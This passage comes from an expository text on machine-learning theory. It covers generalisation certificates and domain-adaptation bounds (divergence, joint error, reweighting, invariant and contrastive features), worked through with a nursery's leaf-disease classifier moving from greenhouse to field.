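|---|---|---|
| Random subset for training, the rest as a test set | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.8% | 28.1% |
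| Compressed file | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Sample compression (Pick-To-Learn) | 3.9% | 57.1% |

A norm-based bound for the same ResNet-18 came to about 4 × 10²¹ per cent. The best certificate again relies on held-out labels, since the surrogate is trained on a random subset of the training data and tested on the rest. The compressed and PAC-Bayes surrogates also depended on earlier training on part of the data. On CIFAR-10, the best compressed file was about 30 bytes, and the training it described barely improved the model, if at all.

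Göring and colleagues compare this 17.4% with their own 13.0% for a ResNet-18, but the conditions differ. Their certificate holds with 95% confidence instead of 99%, and their network has a lower test error, 4.7%. They also took their unlabelled images from the standard test set, whereas Bazinet and colleagues had to set aside part of the training data. The comparison therefore doesn't show that nearest neighbours make a better surrogate. Testing the fold network directly would tighten Göring and colleagues' certificate, and Bazinet and colleagues' best method is close to this shortcut.

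A disagreement bound is also useful when neither model has a good certificate. Bazinet and colleagues trained two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, to tell positive from negative product reviews, then rounded the models' weights. For the best versions with four bits per weight, they could guarantee that rounding raised the error rate by at most about two percentage points.

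## When the data in use follow a different distribution

All the certificates in the previous section assume that new photographs come from the same distribution as the photographs used to calculate the certificates. Suppose instead that the nursery collects its photographs in a greenhouse and uses the classifier in an open field. The greenhouse distribution is then the source and the field distribution is the target, and L_S(f) and L_T(f) are the expected losses of a predictor f on the source and target respectively.

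In this example, the greenhouse and the field differ only in the share of leaves that are muddy. The classifier misclassifies 2% of clean leaves and 40% of muddy ones. In the greenhouse 5% of leaves are muddy, so L_S is 3.9%. In the field 60% are muddy, so L_T is 24.8%.

The proof of the three-term bound can't bound the field loss, whichever distribution the ghost sample comes from. If it comes from the field, swapping a field photograph with a greenhouse photograph changes the distribution of both samples, so the random signs can't be introduced. If it comes from the greenhouse, every step works, but the ghost sample's average loss has mean L_S, so the proof bounds the greenhouse loss instead.

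More greenhouse photographs make the estimate of 3.9% more precise but don't bring it closer to 24.8%. Lowering δ doesn't help either, because that protects against an unlucky greenhouse sample, and this one may be typical. With 10,000 photographs, the slack would cover the 20.9-point difference only if δ were about 10⁻³⁷⁹, and with more photographs δ would have to be even smaller.

Under a shift, a large sample is also no longer a reliable test of whether a hypothesis class is suitable. In ordinary learning, as Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues point out in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), a large sample reveals an unsuitable class because every predictor in it has a high training loss. When the distribution shifts, one predictor in the class can match the source labels perfectly even though none matches the target labels.

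### A bound with two transfer terms

To bound L_T, we need transfer terms that connect the two distributions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use two of them. For the 0–1 loss, every predictor f in the class satisfies

L_T(f) ≤ L_S(f) + Div + λ.

Div is the divergence between the source and target distributions. Two predictors in the class may disagree at different rates on source inputs and target inputs, and Div is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of predictors. λ is the joint error, the smallest value of L_S + L_T that a single predictor in the class can reach.

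To prove the bound, let f* be the predictor that attains λ. If f is wrong on a target input, then either f* is wrong on it or the two disagree, so L_T(f) is at most L_T(f*) plus their disagreement rate on the target. That rate is at most their disagreement rate on the source plus Div. Whenever they disagree on a source input, at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most L_S(f) + L_S(f*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

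Suppose that in the mud example the best joint predictor gets 2% wrong in each place, so λ is 4%. If the class contains two predictors that disagree on exactly the muddy leaves, Div is 55 points. The bound is then 3.9 + 55 + 4 = 62.9%, which is valid but far above the true error of 24.8%.

The 2006 version instead compared how often a single predictor labels leaves "diseased" in each place, which isn't enough. Suppose half the greenhouse leaves are both brown and spotted and the other half are neither, while every field leaf is either brown or spotted but not both, with equal probability. The class contains the rules "diseased if brown" and "diseased if spotted". Each rule labels half the leaves diseased in both places, so the 2006 divergence is zero, and λ is also zero because the rule based on brownness is always right. But the rule based on spots is perfect in the greenhouse and always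 wrong in the field. The 2010 divergence is 1, because the two rules give the same answer on every greenhouse leaf and opposite answers on every field leaf.

With a fixed representation, the same bound applies to the features, and both Div and λ then depend on the feature map.

### Estimating the divergence from unlabelled data

The divergence doesn't involve labels, so unlabelled photographs from both places are enough to estimate it. The nursery marks each photograph with its place of origin and trains a classifier to tell the places apart. If there are equal numbers from each place and the best classifier has an error rate e, the corresponding difference in rates is 1 − 2e. An error rate of 50% gives a difference of zero, and 5% gives 0.9. To estimate Div itself, the nursery must search over every rule of the form "these two predictors disagree".

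The 2010 theorem also includes a term that allows for sampling. For a class of VC dimension 3 and δ = 0.05, this term is 32 percentage points with 10,000 unlabelled photographs from each place and 3.8 points with a million. Finding the best classifier is a harder problem, because it is computationally intractable even for linear rules. An ordinary training program may fail to find it and so underestimate the divergence, but a valid bound needs an upper limit on the divergence.

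The estimate can still help compare representations. In 2006, Ben-David and colleagues studied a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, trained on financial news and tested on biomedical abstracts. They compared the original three million features with a random projection to 200 features and with structural correspondence learning, which relates words to a few "pivot" features common in both kinds of text. They measured divergence on a scale from 0 to 2.

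| Representation | Training loss | Estimated divergence | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

The random projection made the two kinds of text hard to tell apart, but it discarded information needed for the task. Structural correspondence learning had the lowest target error because it kept both the source error and the distance between the two distributions low.

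### Why λ needs target labels

Even unlimited unlabelled data is not enough to estimate λ, because λ includes a loss on the target, and two targets can have the same input distribution but opposite labels. Ben-David and colleagues observed in 2010 that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. In their experiments with product reviews, they assumed λ was negligible, since words of praise and complaint mean much the same for books as for clothes.

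They also worked out how to weight source and target examples when some target labels are available. The sampling error falls as the target sample grows, but the error from using the wrong distribution does not. With a VC dimension of 1,601 and a total divergence of 0.715, values chosen to resemble the review data, once there are about 3,130 labelled target examples, giving any weight to source data makes their bound worse, even if the source sample is infinite.

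### Identical features, opposite labels

The bound seems to support learning features that give a low source loss and look the same in the source and target domains, although changing the features also changes λ. Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) take this approach by training the feature map to make a second network worse at classifying examples by domain.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a single number as input. Source inputs are uniform on (−1, 0), with label 1 above −1/2 and label 0 below. Target inputs are uniform on (1, 2), with label 1 below 3/2 and label 0 above. The rule that assigns label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 and label 0 elsewhere makes no mistakes on either distribution, so λ = 0 for the class of intervals.

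If the feature map adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both feature distributions are uniform on (0, 1), so Div = 0 for any class. But source inputs are labelled 1 when their feature is above 1/2, and target inputs are labelled 1 when it is below 1/2. A rule that predicts 1 when the feature is above 1/2 therefore has a source loss of 0 and a target loss of 1.

No other rule avoids the problem. Whatever a rule answers at a given feature value, it is right for one domain and wrong for the other, so L_S + L_T = 1 for every rule and λ = 1. The bound for "1 above 1/2" is

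L_T ≤ 0 + 0 + 1.

The bound holds with equality, and λ accounts for the entire loss. The nursery would see a perfect training score and zero divergence, but it could not measure λ.

Before the mapping, the bound for a perfect source rule was also 1, but with Div = 1 and λ = 0. Div was 1 because two intervals can disagree on all source inputs and on no target inputs. Matching the features therefore only moved the 1 from Div, which the nursery can estimate, to λ, which it can't. It also made the actual result worse, since on the original inputs any interval that fits the source perfectly is wrong on at most half of the target.

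Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound that replaces λ with the average difference between the source and target labelling rules. Its Rademacher and slack terms shrink as n grows, but the labelling term, which is 1 after the mapping in the example, stays the same.

Different label proportions cause a related problem. Suppose 10% of greenhouse leaves and 50% of field leaves are diseased. If the features have the same distribution in both places, any head labels the same share p of leaves as diseased in both. Its loss is at least |p − 0.1| in the greenhouse and |p − 0.5| in the field, so the two losses total at least 40 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues use information theory to prove a more general inequality. It also covers features whose distributions match only approximately, but its minimum for the total here is only 7 points.

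They then trained DANN on four transfers between digit datasets with different label proportions. Target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), adversarial training is therefore appropriate only when some representation can discard the differences between domains while keeping the information about the labels.

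### Reweighting the source sample

A guarantee without λ is possible under two strong assumptions. The first, covariate shift, is that the distribution of inputs may change but the probability of each label for a given input does not. The second, overlap, is that every kind of target input can also occur in the source. The nursery can then weight each greenhouse photograph by how common its kind is in the field relative to the greenhouse.

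In the mud example, muddy leaves get a weight of 0.60/0.05 = 12 and clean leaves get a weight of 0.40/0.95 = 0.42. The weighted source loss has a mean of 24.8%, which is exactly the target loss. But one photograph can now contribute a loss of 12, so Hoeffding's slack for a fixed predictor and 10,000 photographs rises from 1.2 to 14.7 points.

Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 published bounds for changed distributions. Even under these assumptions, 22 contained a term that cannot be estimated without target labels, and none of the 25 had been calculated in full in its original paper. They then evaluated four PAC-Bayes bounds on digits and chest X-rays, with data constructed to satisfy both assumptions and a largest weight of about 11. All four were vacuous when the prior was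 not trained on any data. Training the prior on part of the source data made some non-vacuous, including the weighted bound, for which Breitholtz and Johansson treated the weights as known exactly.

Covariate shift can't be verified statistically, and a learned representation can break it. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the original inputs satisfy covariate shift, but the source and target distributions don't overlap until a mapping makes them overlap completely and breaks covariate shift. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) also concludes that successful adaptation often depends entirely on assumptions about quantities nobody can observe.

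### Contrastive features that keep the domains apart

Contrastive training can transfer well without making the domains look alike. In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained features on unlabelled images from both domains, then fine-tuned the network on labelled source images. On DomainNet, a collection that includes photographs and sketches, a classifier identified an image's domain from these features with 8% error, compared with 14% for DANN features. Yet target accuracy was almost the same, at 44.9% for contrastive training and 45.8% for the best version of DANN. A small divergence is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good transfer.

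Their explanation concerns the random crops and colour changes that produce positive pairs. Suppose the leaves form four groups, healthy and diseased in each place. Of every 16 positive pairs, 10 stay within one group, 3 differ only in place, 2 differ only in health, and 1 differs in both. In their model, a contrastive feature that separates healthy from diseased leaves scores 10 + 3 − 2 − 1 = 10, and one that separates the places scores 10 − 3 + 2 − 1 = 8. A mixed feature, which groups diseased greenhouse leaves with healthy field leaves, scores 10 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 6.

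With room for three features, training keeps a constant feature, the health feature and the place feature. Only the health feature varies within the greenhouse, so a head trained there relies on it and also works in the field. But if the weight of pairs that differ only in place falls from 3 to 0.5, the health feature scores 7.5 and the mixed feature scores 8.5. Training then keeps the mixed feature instead, and a head trained in the greenhouse misclassifies every leaf in the field.

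The general theorem requires unlabelled target data during training and assumes that pairs form at random with four such probabilities. It also assumes that a pair is more likely to differ only in class or only in domain than in both. Shen and colleagues estimated the probabilities on two image collections and found that this second assumption held. Across 12 pairs of DomainNet domains, a formula fitted to the ratios of the probabilities explained 78% of the variation in target accuracy, after allowing for how hard each target domain was.

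### Domains absent from training

In domain generalisation, even unlabelled target data are unavailable until after training. Alvandi and Rezaei (2025), in *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization*, extend the latent-class bound of Arora and colleagues to this setting. They assume that features have length at most R, that the loss changes by at most K times the change in the score, and that each class's mean feature vector moves by at most ε. The difference between two class means then moves by at most 2ε, so the mean classifier's loss with the new means is at most

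(L_con − τ)/(1 − τ) + 2KRε,

plus complexity and slack terms that shrink with more tuples. As before, L_con is the contrastive loss and τ the probability of a class collision. In the earlier example, L_con = 0.28 and τ = 0.1 gave a bound of 0.20. With K = R = 1 and ε = 0.1, it doubles to 0.40.

Alvandi and Rezaei print the penalty for distribution shift with a minus sign, which would mean a larger shift improves the guarantee, but their assumptions support only a plus sign. For a disease absent from training, they add a penalty proportional to the distance between its mean and the nearest weighted average of the training means. Their proof also assumes that positives are drawn independently from a class, so it has no term for the internal discrepancy that arises when positives are crops of one photograph.

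More seriously, the loss in this theorem is computed with the new class means but on test photographs from the old distribution. Suppose a single feature is 1 for every diseased greenhouse leaf and −1 for every healthy one. In the field, half the diseased leaves have the value 3 and half −1, while half the healthy leaves have −3 and half 1. The class means are unchanged, so ε = 0, but the mean classifier gets half the field leaves wrong. To cover field photographs, the theorem would need to limit how much the whole distribution of features within each class changes.

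The experiments support using mean shift as a rough indicator of difficulty. On CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, accuracy fell almost linearly as the shift grew. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the contrastive features with a trained head gave the following accuracies.

| Domain | Mean shift | Two classes | Seven classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 3.43 | 81.5% | 31.3% |
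| Paintings | 4.65 | 76.6% | 25.1% |
| Cartoons | 5.50 | 72.5% | 50.0% |
| Sketches | 7.72 | 66.4% | 26.0% |

The pattern holds for two classes but not for seven, where cartoons do best despite their large shift. Measuring the shift exactly also requires labels, so Alvandi and Rezaei suggest clustering the features instead.

Other recent work uses several training domains. Lewis, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control*, use domain labels to make contrastive features more alike across domains. This improved accuracy on an unseen domain in a variant of MNIST under covariate shift. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) argues for comparing domains by the joint distribution of inputs and labels instead of by inputs alone. This comparison would detect the reversed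 labels in Zhao and colleagues' example, but it needs labels from both domains.

*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) assumes that some predictor does reasonably well on every domain, and uses a sample of training domains to bound the error on unseen ones. If a few representative domains approximate all the others, the relevant measure of complexity is at most the number of representatives. This setup resembles the assumption that tasks are random draws from an environment, and the guarantee does not cover a domain unlike any in the population.

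### A labelled sample from the new distribution

If the nursery can label 200 random field photographs, it can bound the greenhouse classifier's field error without Div or λ. Suppose the classifier gets 50 of them wrong. Hoeffding's inequality then limits its field error to 33.7% with 95% confidence. This is a new i.i.d. guarantee for the field, calculated from the field photographs alone.

The ImageNet-V2 certificates of Göring and colleagues rest on labelled ImageNet-V2 images, so they cover further images from ImageNet-V2. They do not carry a guarantee over from ImageNet, although Göring and colleagues describe them as extending to distribution shift. Likewise, the nursery's 33.7% applies to the field as it was when photographed. If a wet season makes 90% of the leaves muddy, the classifier's error rises to 36.2%, and the nursery needs another sample.
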